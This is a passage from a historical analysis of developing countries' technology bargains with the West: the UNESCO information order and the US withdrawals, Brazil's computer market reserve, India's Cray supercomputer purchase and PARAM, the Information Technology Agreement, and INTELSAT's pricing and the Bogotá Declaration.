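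The press-freedom objection was decisive against the 1975 draft, which would have given governments grounds to police foreign reporting. It was much weaker against the 1978 and 1980 texts, which dropped that power. It also didn't answer the complaint about concentration, since ending all censorship would not have given a poor country a news agency that could sell abroad. Leonard Sussman, an American delegate to UNESCO, thought Western journalists had generally failed to distinguish requests for communication facilities from threats to the press.

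### The American notice of December 1983

UNESCO's constitution originally had no rule on withdrawal. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left in 1952 and 1953, and Poland accused the organisation of becoming a "docile instrument of the cold war". Members then added a clause that makes a withdrawal take effect on 31 December of the year after notice is given. South Africa later withdrew over UNESCO publications about race, and Portugal over resolutions on its colonies. None of these states paid a large share of the budget.

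The United States gave notice on 28 December 1983, so it could leave after little more than the required year. When two American diplomats delivered the letter, M'Bow barely glanced at it, according to Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO*. A State Department spokesman said the United States was leaving because UNESCO had "extraneously politicized virtually every subject it deals with", had shown hostility to the free market and the free press, and had let its budget grow without restraint (*United States informs UNESCO of intent to withdraw*).

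The letter was milder. Secretary of State George Shultz (1983), in *Retiro de Estados Unidos de la UNESCO*, acknowledged that the General Conference that autumn had produced some good results and thanked M'Bow for his part in them. But he argued that if those results were the best UNESCO could do, there was little hope that it would return to its founding principles. The United States would use the money for other forms of cooperation.

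M'Bow replied in January 1984 that the General Conference had taken the great majority of its decisions since 1976 by consensus, with the United States joining the consensus. He also pointed out that the budget had fallen by about 13 per cent, from $430.7 million for 1982–83 to $374.4 million for 1984–85. More than two-thirds of members had been ready to approve a higher figure, and he had proposed the lower one to satisfy the rest. The dollar figures overstate the saving, because UNESCO spent much of its money in French francs and the dollar had risen sharply.

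M'Bow also quoted a 1979 report by the US Comptroller General, Congress's auditor, which found UNESCO's planning and budgeting procedures more advanced than those of the other UN agencies it studied. The complaints about his management were better founded. Time reported that some employees had better connections than qualifications, and that the personnel director was a cousin of M'Bow's wife.

The United States used the year of notice to press for reforms. Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary of state responsible for international organisations, sent M'Bow detailed suggestions in July 1984. Documents released by the CIA (1984) show that officials met in November to consider whether UNESCO had changed enough to justify another presidential review. On 20 December Shultz confirmed that the United States would leave, but wrote that it might one day return if UNESCO reformed enough.

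The US withdrawal cost UNESCO about a quarter of its income. Kroeger's *UNESCO Pullout Intent Is Reform* puts the American contribution at $47 million of a $187.2 million annual budget. All Western countries together paid at least 69 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US; other nations seek reform from within* (1983), so a wider Western exit would have been ruinous.

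The two sides also disagreed about whether the United States owed its 1985 contribution. UNESCO's budget covered 1984 and 1985, and the United States was leaving halfway through. M'Bow asked four jurists for an opinion, which appears in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, a collection of the official documents. Three of the four concluded that the United States owed its share for both years, because the debt arose when the General Conference approved the budget. Shultz maintained that American credits at UNESCO exceeded any debts. When members were drafting the withdrawal clause in 1954, the American delegation had proposed that a departing state remain liable for the whole budget period.

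Britain gave notice at the end of 1984 and left at the end of 1985, with complaints about politicisation and management like the American ones. It had paid a little under 5 per cent of UNESCO's budget. Singapore left at the same time, mainly because it considered its assessed contribution too high. Singapore belonged to the G77 and required its newspapers to hold a government licence, so concern for press freedom can hardly explain its departure.

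### Whether the information order caused the exit

In a State Department memorandum of February 1984, printed with Shultz's letter, the department's communications consultant, William Harley, wrote that discontent with UNESCO's work on communication was one of the largest concerns behind the withdrawal but not the main reason for it. The decision followed a six-month review of the whole US relationship with UNESCO. Even so, the memorandum described the new order as a way for governments to define "responsible" journalism and control what reporters wrote about them.

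The timing also counts against the information order as the main cause. The proposals were most threatening in 1975 and 1976, when the draft declaration still made states responsible for their media. The United States stayed in UNESCO, negotiated, and joined the consensus on milder texts in 1978 and 1980. It gave notice in December 1983, a month after a General Conference whose atmosphere its own representatives had praised. Jean Gerard, the American ambassador and one of the two diplomats who delivered the notice, had spoken for the Western states at the close of that conference and said they could be proud of much of its work.

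The government in Washington had changed. Nordenstreng argues that Reagan's administration was abandoning multilateral diplomacy and used UNESCO to warn other states that a majority would not outvote the great powers. He quotes a former Carter administration official who called UNESCO "the Grenada of the United Nations", after the small Caribbean island that American troops had invaded in October 1983.

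This explains the timing of the withdrawal better than the choice of UNESCO. The United States remained in most other UN agencies, many of which also had Southern majorities and growing budgets. The tactic also predated Reagan, since the United States had left the International Labour Organization in 1977 over alleged politicisation and returned in 1980.

The information order was one reason the United States singled out UNESCO. It had turned publishers and broadcasters against the organisation, and no other industry could reach the public as easily. They ran a campaign called "Danger at the UN", which accused a "coalition of tyrannies" of planning to muzzle the free press. Time noted with some surprise that the liberal New York Times and Washington Post welcomed the decision to leave. UNESCO's spending on communications was too small to explain this hostility. It came to $22 million in the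 1981–83 budget, according to the Heritage Foundation, or around $7 million a year out of about $200 million.

UNESCO's reputation did not recover after it softened its texts. By 1983 its resolutions described the new order as "an evolving and continuous process" and dealt mostly with technical assistance, but critics could still quote the earlier drafts. Elsewhere in the UN, the majority was still outvoting Northern countries, as in the 1982 General Assembly vote on direct satellite broadcasting.

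On this evidence, the information order was a contributing cause of the US withdrawal. Without it, the Reagan administration would still have had grievances over Israel, the budget and M'Bow, but less public support for leaving and less reason to start with UNESCO. If UNESCO had dropped the new order in 1983, it would probably have been too late to keep the United States in.

### UNESCO's retreat in 1989

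M'Bow failed to win a third term in 1987, and Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist, succeeded him. In 1989 the General Conference adopted a new communication strategy. It still sought a wider and better balanced flow of information, but "without any obstacle to freedom of expression", and it concentrated on helping developing countries build their own media. The new order disappeared from UNESCO's programme. UNESCO also let the MacBride report go out of print, as Nordenstreng's *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO* (2010) recounts.

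The General Assembly mentioned the order as an evolving process for a while longer. The coalition behind it was breaking up because communist governments were falling in Eastern Europe. Yugoslavia, which had run much of the news pool, soon disintegrated too. Supporters kept discussing the idea at yearly academic meetings, and their arguments reappeared at the UN's summits on the information society in the 2000s.

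### What the communication programme delivered

The IPDC outlasted the New World Information and Communication Order that had produced it. Member states contributed voluntarily to a common fund, and an intergovernmental council chose the projects, such as equipment for a rural radio station or training for a national news agency. By UNESCO's own count, the programme spent roughly $120 million on about 2,000 projects in some 140 countries over its first four decades, or around $3 million a year and about $60,000 per project.

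The weakness was in the funding, because the North had agreed to a programme without agreeing to an amount, and donors could reduce their gifts without breaking any promise. According to an American analysis published online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), the United States proposed the IPDC and gave it some money, then lost interest as UNESCO absorbed the programme and politics entered its work. The Heritage Foundation attacked the projects themselves in its paper *The IPDC*, which objected to support for Southern news agencies that, in its view, belonged to an ideological war against the free market. The South had wanted the fund to create alternative sources of this kind.

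Washington preferred to give aid directly. At one point in the 1980s, American assistance for communications reached $500 million a year, according to Revolutions in Communication, more than four times what the IPDC raised in 40 years. Most of it was loans for satellite ground stations and other telecommunications infrastructure, rather than help for newspapers and broadcasters. Some of this money may have been a concession to the campaign at UNESCO, but it also created customers for telecommunications equipment, so the campaign was at most part of the reason for the aid.

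| Test | Information order (1980 resolution) | IPDC |
|---|---|---|
| Concluded? | No: members adopted a non-binding text, and no rules took effect | Yes |
| Technology holders joined and stayed? | No | No: the United States and Britain left with UNESCO, though other Western donors stayed |
| Measurable access for the South? | No | Yes, on a small scale |
| Lasted ten years? | No: UNESCO replaced it in 1989 | Yes |

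The IPDC passes three tests, but it shows how little a bargain can deliver when the technology holders decide how much to give. The South gave up its claim to regulate the news in return for an unspecified amount of help, so it had nothing left to withhold if the help was small.

### Returns and later withdrawals

The members that had left UNESCO were slow to return after it changed course. Britain rejoined in 1997, after Labour replaced the Conservative government that had withdrawn, and Singapore rejoined in 2007. The United States returned in October 2003, 14 years after the new communication strategy. President George W. Bush had announced the return in September 2002, in a speech to the UN General Assembly seeking support against Iraq. UNESCO's reforms made these returns possible, but domestic political needs determined their timing.

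In 2011 UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to any UN agency that does so, and the United States stopped paying its dues while remaining a member. *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO* (Nauert, 2017) cited the mounting arrears as one reason for leaving, along with the need for reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias".

President Biden's administration rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 with a plan to pay the debt. Two years later President Trump's administration again gave notice of withdrawal. Bruce (2025), in *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, accused UNESCO of advancing "divisive social and cultural causes". Bruce also objected to Palestine's membership and to UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, calling the goals a "globalist, ideological agenda".

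| US notice | Took or takes effect | Main stated reasons | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 1983 | 31 December 1984 | Politicisation, hostility to the free market and free press, budget growth | October 2003 |
| 12 October 2017 | 31 December 2018 | Arrears, need for reform, anti-Israel bias | July 2023 |
| 22 July 2025 | 31 December 2026 | Social and cultural causes, the Sustainable Development Goals, Palestine's membership | |

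The information order played no part in the two later withdrawal notices. Republican administrations gave all three notices, but a Republican administration also brought the United States back in 2003. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) add in *Here We Go Again* that administrations of both parties had opposed Palestine's admission, so a change of president would not remove every grievance.

The threat of withdrawal has also lost some of its financial force. UNESCO sought other contributors after the earlier withdrawals, and the United States now supplies about 8 per cent of its budget, according to WACC's *US exit from UNESCO underscores need for civil society to step up*. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general in 2025, called the US decision to leave disappointing but expected. Her successor, Khaled el-Enany, has since offered UNESCO as a "moderator" in the debate on the risks of AI, according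 to Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). From 2027, UNESCO would have to fill that role without the United States as a member.

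## Computers for Brazil and India in the 1980s

While UNESCO's members argued about news agencies, Brazil and India were trying to get computers. Brazil kept foreign makers out of its market for small computers so that its own firms could learn to build them. India asked to buy one of the best American supercomputers. Neither country was working through a UN majority, so the United States dealt with each separately. It threatened Brazil with tariffs and used export licences to restrict what India could buy.

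### Brazil's market reserve

In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the small-computer market for national firms. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) describes a policy that sought technological autonomy and shut out foreign companies almost completely. IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes in Brazil, but no foreign company could make microcomputers there. The reserve gradually spread to other data-processing equipment and its components. In October 1984 Congress wrote the policy into an informatics law that guaranteed the reserve for eight more years.

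A government agency, the Special Secretariat for Informatics, enforced the rules. A Brazilian company that wanted a foreign product needed the agency's permission, and the agency could refuse if a Brazilian firm made an equivalent. Local manufacturers mainly reverse-engineered foreign computers, first simple 8-bit machines and later the IBM PC. Their legal output rose from 614 microcomputers in 1980 to about 183,000 in 1986.

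### The Section 301 case

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the president retaliate against foreign practices that he judges unfair, without waiting for an international ruling. The Reagan administration announced a case against Brazil's informatics policy on 7 September 1985, Brazil's independence day. It had opened the case on its own initiative, according to a briefing in the CIA's archive. GATT's *United States Investigation of Brazilian Informatics Law and Practices* (1985) records that Brazil regretted the decision in a note to other GATT members.

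In October 1986 Reagan found Brazil's computer policy unreasonable and a burden on US commerce. He later suspended most of the case because Brazil narrowed its import restrictions and its Chamber of Deputies passed a bill protecting software copyright. By the end of June 1987 only the part about American investment was still active, according to the Reagan Library's *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1987).

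The dispute intensified again in September 1987, when the secretariat refused to let six Brazilian computer companies import MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system, because the Brazilian firm Scopus made a "functionally equivalent" one called SISNE (Los Angeles Times, *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil*). On 13 November, Reagan said the decision effectively banned American companies from Brazil's software market (statement, Reagan Library). He announced that he would raise tariffs on Brazilian exports to offset lost sales, which he put at $105 million, and would prohibit imports of Brazilian computer products.

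Brazil asked for consultations under GATT. It also allowed version 3.3 of MS-DOS while still barring the earlier versions that SISNE could replace. Tech Monitor called this concession an "unconvincing sop". In 1988 the US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, postponed the sanctions to see how Brazil would apply its new software law. He doubted that Brazil could apply the law fairly but wanted to give the country "the benefit of the doubt", according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Postpones Curbs on Trade With Brazil*.

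The threat had therefore led Brazil to grant software copyright and admit one version of one program, but the reserve on hardware stayed in place until domestic politics ended it. By the late 1980s the policy had little popular support, and exporters such as car makers blamed it for the cost of computer-controlled machine tools. Fernando Collor promised during the presidential campaign to dismantle the system by the end of 1992, and did so after taking office in 1990.

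The United States has since used Section 301 against Brazil again, in a case that covers digital trade and electronic payments, along with ethanol and deforestation. The Government of Brazil responded in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026).

### What the reserve cost and what it built

Comparing computer prices across countries is difficult because the machines differ. Luzio and Greenstein used hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price. They collected the prices of 513 Brazilian models from lists that the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* published from 1984 to 1992, and recorded each model's memory, disk size, processor type, age and other features. The regression accounts for these features, so any remaining change from one quarter to the next is a change in the price of an equivalent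 machine. They then compared the results with an American study that used the same method.

Brazilian microcomputers improved quickly, with the price of an equivalent machine falling by about 4.6 per cent a quarter from 1984 to 1990, but they fell further behind American ones. In 1985 a buyer in Brazil got what an American buyer had got for the same money in mid-1981, and by 1990 the gap had grown to more than five years. Once Collor promised to open the market, firms closed inefficient product lines and cut prices by about 15 per cent a quarter.

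Luzio and Greenstein summarise the price gap as 70 to 100 per cent, but their yearly ratios fit that range only at the start. By those ratios, a Brazilian machine cost about 87 per cent more than its American equivalent in 1984 and about 27 per cent more in 1988. The later figures are less reliable because the government froze or managed the official exchange rate for parts of the period. The estimate of how many years Brazil lagged is more reliable.

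Luzio and Greenstein also estimated what Brazilian buyers lost. If free imports would have cut prices by a share *k*, and buyers spent *S* on legal machines, the loss is roughly *kS*(1 + 0.75*k*). Here *kS* is the amount overpaid, and the remaining 0.75*k*²*S* allows for the computers people would have bought at the lower price. In 1984 *k* was 0.466 and *S* was $126.5 million, so the loss was about $80 million. Over the five years to 1988 it came to $716 million, a third of all spending on legal machines. The journal version (Luzio and Greenstein 1995) gives a lower share, close to 20 per cent.

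Large companies and public bodies bore most of this cost, because inspectors could easily raid them. Individuals bought smuggled computers, which by one estimate made up 65 per cent of the market in 1991. Brazilian manufacturers also suffered, because local-content rules made them buy components at two to five times the international price.

The estimate leaves out producers' gains and any lasting value in the skills they acquired. Luzio and Greenstein could not measure the producers' gains, but said that even gains of only half the buyers' losses would have been a large benefit to the firms. In that case, the net loss would be around $360 million over five years, before counting the skills.

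Brazil developed real computing skills. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* describes the country as one of the world's major makers of microcomputers, and Scopus had written an operating system good enough for the state to treat it as a substitute for Microsoft's. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* credits Brazil's policy with drawing Brazilian banks and industrial groups into the business and limiting the influence of foreign companies for more than a decade. Mexico, whose policy was less ambitious, at first persuaded foreign companies to accept minority stakes in joint ventures.

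Much of this capacity disappeared when the protection ended. Many engineers lost their jobs in the early 1990s, and those who stayed employed often became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals. Bank automation lasted longer. Itautec, which belonged to the Itaú bank's parent group, was still making cash machines in the 2010s. The reserve trained people and created companies, but few of them could compete with imports, and they had hardly tried to export.

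### India's request for a Cray

India wanted a supercomputer, officially to forecast the monsoon. Its existing computers took more than 150 hours to produce a ten-day forecast that a supercomputer could finish in five hours. The fastest supercomputers came from Cray Research, an American company. They could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, was developing missiles, and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union.

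Accounts of the affair often mention CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, but India was not one of its targets. The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949 to keep Western goods and technology from adding to the military strength of the Soviet bloc (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995, *Building on the Basics*). Its members agreed on lists of sensitive goods, and each government enforced them through its own export licences. A separate plan from 1984 governed supercomputer sales to almost every country other than the United States, Japan and Canada (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). A group of US agencies led by the Commerce Department negotiated the conditions of sale with the manufacturers, and Japan ran a similar system. Hardly anyone outside the United States and Japan made supercomputers, so India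 had almost nowhere else to buy one. It was interested in a Japanese machine, but in November 1986 the US and Japanese governments agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale.

At first, the main obstacle was Washington's demands that Americans operate the computer and that inspectors be allowed to arrive unannounced. India rejected both as an infringement of its sovereignty. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement that was widely believed to drop them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

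India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* called this the first American sale of such a machine to a non-Western country with close ties to Moscow. The next month, a minister told the Indian parliament that the smaller model met India's needs and used the same processor as the larger one (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987)).

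The national weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, dedicated the Cray computer on 25 March 1989. It came with strict conditions, and *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it remained under direct American security until 1994. The restrictions had some effect. According to a 1992 report in the *Times of India*, Indian engineers who wanted to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles were turned away.

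A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore around 1990, but for two years the Bush administration could not decide how to prevent its use in weapons work. Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, reports that Washington wanted Cray employees stationed at the institute, and India refused. India withdrew in December 1992. By then no one else wanted the computer, and Cray was using it to test spare parts.

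### Whether denial produced PARAM

In August 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years to build an Indian supercomputer. Its budget was 375 million rupees, about $27 million at the exchange rate then, although later accounts convert the sum to $10–12 million. C-DAC used parallel processing, in which many cheap processors each work on part of a problem. It finished the first full machine, PARAM 8000, in August 1991, on schedule and within budget.

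In the popular account, India was angered by the American refusal and built a computer as good as a Cray. The Better India, a news site, reports that tests rated PARAM at 5 gigaflops (5 billion calculations a second), making it the second-fastest computer in the world. Goswami (2026) argues more carefully in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that countries with strong science can turn denial into an advantage, and cites supercomputers as one example. However, Goswami dates the restrictions to India's nuclear tests of 1998, more than ten years after the United States refused India the X-MP/24.

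The speed figures are either peak or sustained. Peak speed is what the processors could do if none of them had to wait. Sustained speed is what the computer achieves on real programs, and on early parallel machines it was much lower because processors spent time exchanging data. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* gives both for PARAM. The peak figures for the two Crays in the table are approximate and depend on the version.

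| Computer | What happened | Peak speed (megaflops) | Sustained speed (megaflops) | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/24 | Refused, 1987 | About 420–470 | | 2, by Cray |
| Cray X-MP/14 | Supplied, 1989 | About 210–235 | | 1, by Cray |
| PARAM 8000, 256 nodes | Finished, 1991 | 1,000 | 100–200 | British transputers |
| PARAM 8600 | Finished, 1992–93 | 6,000 reported for a large system | 100–200 for 16 nodes | Intel i860, with transputers |

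On real programs, PARAM 8000 was roughly as fast as the Cray that India already had, and probably slower than the one it had been refused. NEC of Japan had already introduced a model with a peak of about 22 gigaflops, so PARAM 8000 was not the second-fastest computer in the world.

The press of the time also made the mistake of comparing computers by their theoretical peak speeds. Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, reported that the newest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that the Bangalore institute had ordered. PARAM's six gigaflops divided by 28 is about 214 megaflops, the peak speed of a single X-MP processor, so the report was comparing peak speeds. Auerbach added that PARAM was far less powerful than Cray's best models.

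PARAM also depended on foreign chips, although C-DAC's engineers put in more than 300 person-years and wrote over a million lines of software. The first version used transputers from the British firm Inmos, which the American embargo did not cover, as Geospatial World notes. The next version used Intel's i860, so an American company was selling India chips that could be used to build a supercomputer while the United States withheld complete machines. A ban that also covered processors would have been much harder to get around.

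The order of events weakens the popular claim further. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had a parallel computer, Flosolver, running on Intel chips by 1986, before Washington refused India the X-MP/24. C-DAC began work after Washington had approved the smaller Cray. Patnaik names the delays over the Cray as a major reason for the programme, along with a belief that India had the talent to do the work itself. The denial brought the project money and urgency, but India already had the skills and the basic approach. Laboratories in Europe and the United States were building similar machines without facing an embargo.

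Even so, PARAM was useful. A basic system cost $350,000, compared with $10 million for a Cray. C-DAC sold about 30 in the first five years, including a few to universities and institutes abroad. An eight-node PARAM cut the time needed to process a satellite radar image from eight hours to 40 minutes. But the weather centre, NCMRWF, whose request had started the effort, kept buying American computers. Its history lists Cray machines in 2001, 2006 and 2017 and IBM machines in 2010 and 2013.

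American supporters of the controls also counted the affair as a success. An article in The Washington Post (1990) had warned against officials who wanted to sell supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India, all of which had secret nuclear and missile programmes. When the Bangalore sale collapsed, Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control said that India's need to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". That is a reasonable position if the aim was to make weapons design slower and more expensive. How much the controls slowed India, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, is uncertain. *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them* (Siddhartha, 1996) cites a 1990 Los Alamos report that concluded that designing nuclear weapons did not require supercomputers. But a US Department of Energy study found that India's nuclear programme could benefit from them,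 according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

Washington relaxed the controls because powerful computers had become harder to track. Early supercomputers were easy to track, since Cray made few of them and buyers could not run one for long without the company's help. By the 1990s a competent laboratory could join up ordinary workstations. Goodman and colleagues proposed that a control makes sense only while its lower limit is below its upper limit. The lower limit is the speed a determined country can reach with equipment nobody can control, and the upper limit is the speed at which the most worrying military uses begin. They put the lower limit at 4,000–5,000 million theoretical operations per second in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 million by 1997, while one group of military uses began at around 7,000 million.

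In October 1995 the United States significantly loosened its controls on computer sales to India. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, the Indian Institute of Science finally received an American supercomputer in 1996.

### The Information Technology Agreement

In December 1996, at the WTO's first ministerial conference in Singapore, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips, telecommunications equipment and software. The Information Technology Agreement would take effect only if its members covered about 90 per cent of world trade in these goods, and enough governments had joined by the spring of 1997 to meet that condition. Most tariffs had to reach zero by 2000, though India and some other developing countries had until 2005 on certain products. More than 80 WTO members now belong to the agreement. They must give the zero rate to every WTO country,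 including those outside the agreement. Brazil has never joined, so it can sell computers to members free of tariffs and still tax the ones it imports.

India joined the WTO's Information Technology Agreement in 1997. Its commerce ministry later said that the agreement had almost wiped out Indian hardware manufacturing and that China had gained the most. China's share of world exports did grow enormously after it joined in 2003. Part of India's complaint is hard to dismiss, because finished computers entered the country free of duty while local factories still paid tariffs on materials that the agreement did not cover. But Indian manufacturers also had to cope with unreliable power and slow ports, which the agreement had not caused, and cheaper computers helped India's software companies become major exporters. Brazil had instead protected its own manufacturers at the expense of computer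 buyers.

India refused to join when more than 50 WTO members extended the Information Technology Agreement to newer products in 2015. It had also begun charging tariffs on mobile phones and some other electronics, and the European Union, Japan and Taiwan brought cases against it. India replied that its promise covered only the technology of 1996. In 2023 WTO panels largely rejected that argument, because the categories in India's tariff commitments were broad enough to include later products. India appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020, so the rulings are not binding for now.

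| Test | Brazil's market reserve | US–India Cray agreement | Information Technology Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded? | No: Brazil acted alone | Yes | Yes |
| Technology holders joined and stayed? | No | Partly: the United States supplied one machine, but the second sale failed | Yes |
| Measurable access for the South? | Yes, at a high price to buyers | Yes: one supercomputer, with restrictions on its use | Yes for buying computers, disputed for making them |
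| Lasted ten years? | Yes | No: looser export rules overtook it by 1995 | Yes |

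## Satellite systems, orbital positions and images from space

Brazil and India each faced the United States alone over computers, but developing countries usually negotiated together over satellites. They could also withhold telephone traffic, because a satellite link between continents requires a ground station at each end, and the government at the far end decides whether one may operate. Satellites led to four disputes, over who would own the global network, who could place satellites in which orbital positions, who could beam television into another country, and who could sell pictures of another country's land.

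### INTELSAT's shares, votes and prices

In 1961 the General Assembly resolved that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination. The next year the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company to represent the United States in a global system. The Americans had the rockets and satellites, but state telephone monopolies in Europe and elsewhere controlled the other end of almost every route.

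The two sides made an interim agreement on 20 August 1964, and their partnership became INTELSAT. Under Article III (FCDO, 1966), members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions to the cost, which negotiators derived from forecasts of international telephone traffic. COMSAT took 61 per cent, Western European countries about 30 per cent, and Australia, Canada and Japan the rest. Countries that joined later could take up to 17 per cent between them, which would reduce the founders' shares proportionally. COMSAT's share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61). Votes were proportional to shares, so the United States could block any decision, and a poor country that joined had almost no say.

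The members had agreed to replace these terms, and talks on a permanent agreement opened in Washington in February 1969. The network reached full global coverage that year, according to COMSAT's company history. Proposals in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) tied each member's share to its use of the satellites in the previous year. The shares would change every year, and a member that had used no capacity would get a small base share. Governments kept this approach in the permanent agreement, which opened for signature on 20 August 1971. It came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

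Because shares followed use, the United States never had to negotiate a cut in its own share. As other countries' traffic grew, the US share fell from 61 per cent in 1964 to about a quarter in the mid-1980s and about a fifth by the end of the 1990s.

INTELSAT also charged every user the same price for the same type of service, whatever the route. It charged by the half-circuit, the link between one ground station and the satellite. A telephone line needed two, and each country paid for its own. The yearly charge per half-circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to $4,680 in 1981.

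Suppose that in 1981 the network had $1 billion of capital and carried 60,000 half-circuits, of which a small African member used 60 and the United States used 15,000. The traffic and capital figures are invented round numbers, but the price is real.

| | Small African member | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Half-circuits in use | 60 | 15,000 |
| Investment share | 0.1% | 25% |
| Contribution to capital | $1 million | $250 million |
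| Yearly charge | $280,800 | $70.2 million |
| Votes in the Assembly of Parties | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the Board of Governors | 0.1% | 25% |

INTELSAT paid its members for the use of their capital. If it met its target of a 14 per cent return, a small state that had invested $1 million would receive $140,000, half of what it paid in charges. A state with only 12 half-circuits would account for 0.02 per cent of use, but the minimum share was 0.05 per cent, so it would have to invest $500,000.

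Each government had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, but the Board of Governors made most business decisions. Small states had too little weight for their own seats, but five or more members from the same region could send a joint governor, however small their combined share. The rules capped the number of these joint seats. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted vote, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. The second option meant that the United States could not block a decision that nearly everyone else wanted.

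The single price probably mattered more to poor countries than the votes did. Suppose one satellite over the Atlantic has 10,000 half-circuits in use, another over the Indian Ocean has 2,000, and each costs $20 million a year to run. If each region paid its own costs, the yearly charge per half-circuit would be $2,000 in the Atlantic and $10,000 in the Indian Ocean. At a uniform price, everyone pays $3,333. Users on the quiet routes pay a third of what their service costs, and users on the busy routes, mostly Americans and Europeans, pay two-thirds more than their service costs. Improving technology kept lowering the price for everyone, so users on the busy routes could bear the extra charge for a long time.

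INTELSAT also leased spare capacity to countries that wanted satellites for domestic calls and television but could not afford their own. Algeria was the first, in 1975, and more than 20 others had followed by the mid-1980s. By then the network served about 170 countries and territories.

### Privatisation and the duties that survived it

In the example above, a company that served only the Atlantic could undercut INTELSAT by charging $2,500, still make a profit, and leave INTELSAT with the expensive routes. Any shared facility with a uniform price can be undercut in this way, including the public compute facilities that some people propose for AI. For two decades the agreement protected INTELSAT by requiring members to consult the organization before using a rival system that might cause it significant economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan decided that separate American systems were in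 the national interest. PanAmSat, a private company, launched its first satellite in 1988, the year that the first fibre-optic telephone cable crossed the Atlantic.

In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that would restrict INTELSAT's access to the American market unless it became a private company. In July 2001 the members transferred the satellites to Intelsat Ltd, a new company in Bermuda. They kept a small intergovernmental body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to supervise a contract that mainly required the company to maintain global coverage, give access without discrimination, and honour special contracts with customers in the poorest and least connected countries. Those special contracts guaranteed capacity at no more than the 2001 price until 2013.

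Once the price guarantee expired, private owners had less reason than member governments to keep unprofitable routes open. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005, and the Luxembourg operator SES bought it in 2025. ITSO still existed but had little leverage over any of these owners. In 2023 it helped the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, run a satellite course for more than 60 people from Africa and the Arab states (ITU, 2024).

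### The Bogotá Declaration

INTELSAT's satellites were geostationary. A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in one day, so it stays above the same point and a ground antenna does not have to track it. Only one orbit allows this. Satellites that use the same frequencies to serve the same area must also stay a few degrees apart, or an antenna pointed at one will pick up the other. Each frequency band therefore has a limited number of good positions.

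States obtained orbital positions through a procedure that ITU describes as "first come, first served". A government files its plans for a satellite, coordinates them with the governments that have already filed, and enters the result in an international register. Governments that come later must avoid interfering with that satellite. The rule suited states that could already build satellites. Developing countries expected the best positions to be taken by the time they could afford to use them.

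Seven equatorial countries signed the Bogotá Declaration at a meeting in Colombia on 3 December 1976, according to the text reproduced by the Japanese space agency JAXA (*Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, 1976). They were Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire, and Brazil attended as an observer. The signatories argued that the geostationary orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and so is a natural resource of the countries beneath it. Under their claim, anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above one of these countries would need its permission.

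The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of outer space. The equatorial states that claimed the geostationary orbit above their territory in the 1976 Bogotá Declaration replied, correctly, that no treaty defined where space began. Their argument from physics was weaker, because the gravity that holds a satellite in orbit comes from the whole Earth, not just the country below it.

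The claim also divided the South. Most developing countries lie wholly north or south of the equator. The Declaration would have made them dependent on states such as Colombia or Indonesia for orbital positions, instead of leaving them to seek positions after the United States. The equatorial states did not need the positions directly overhead, because a satellite above the Atlantic can serve Colombia well.

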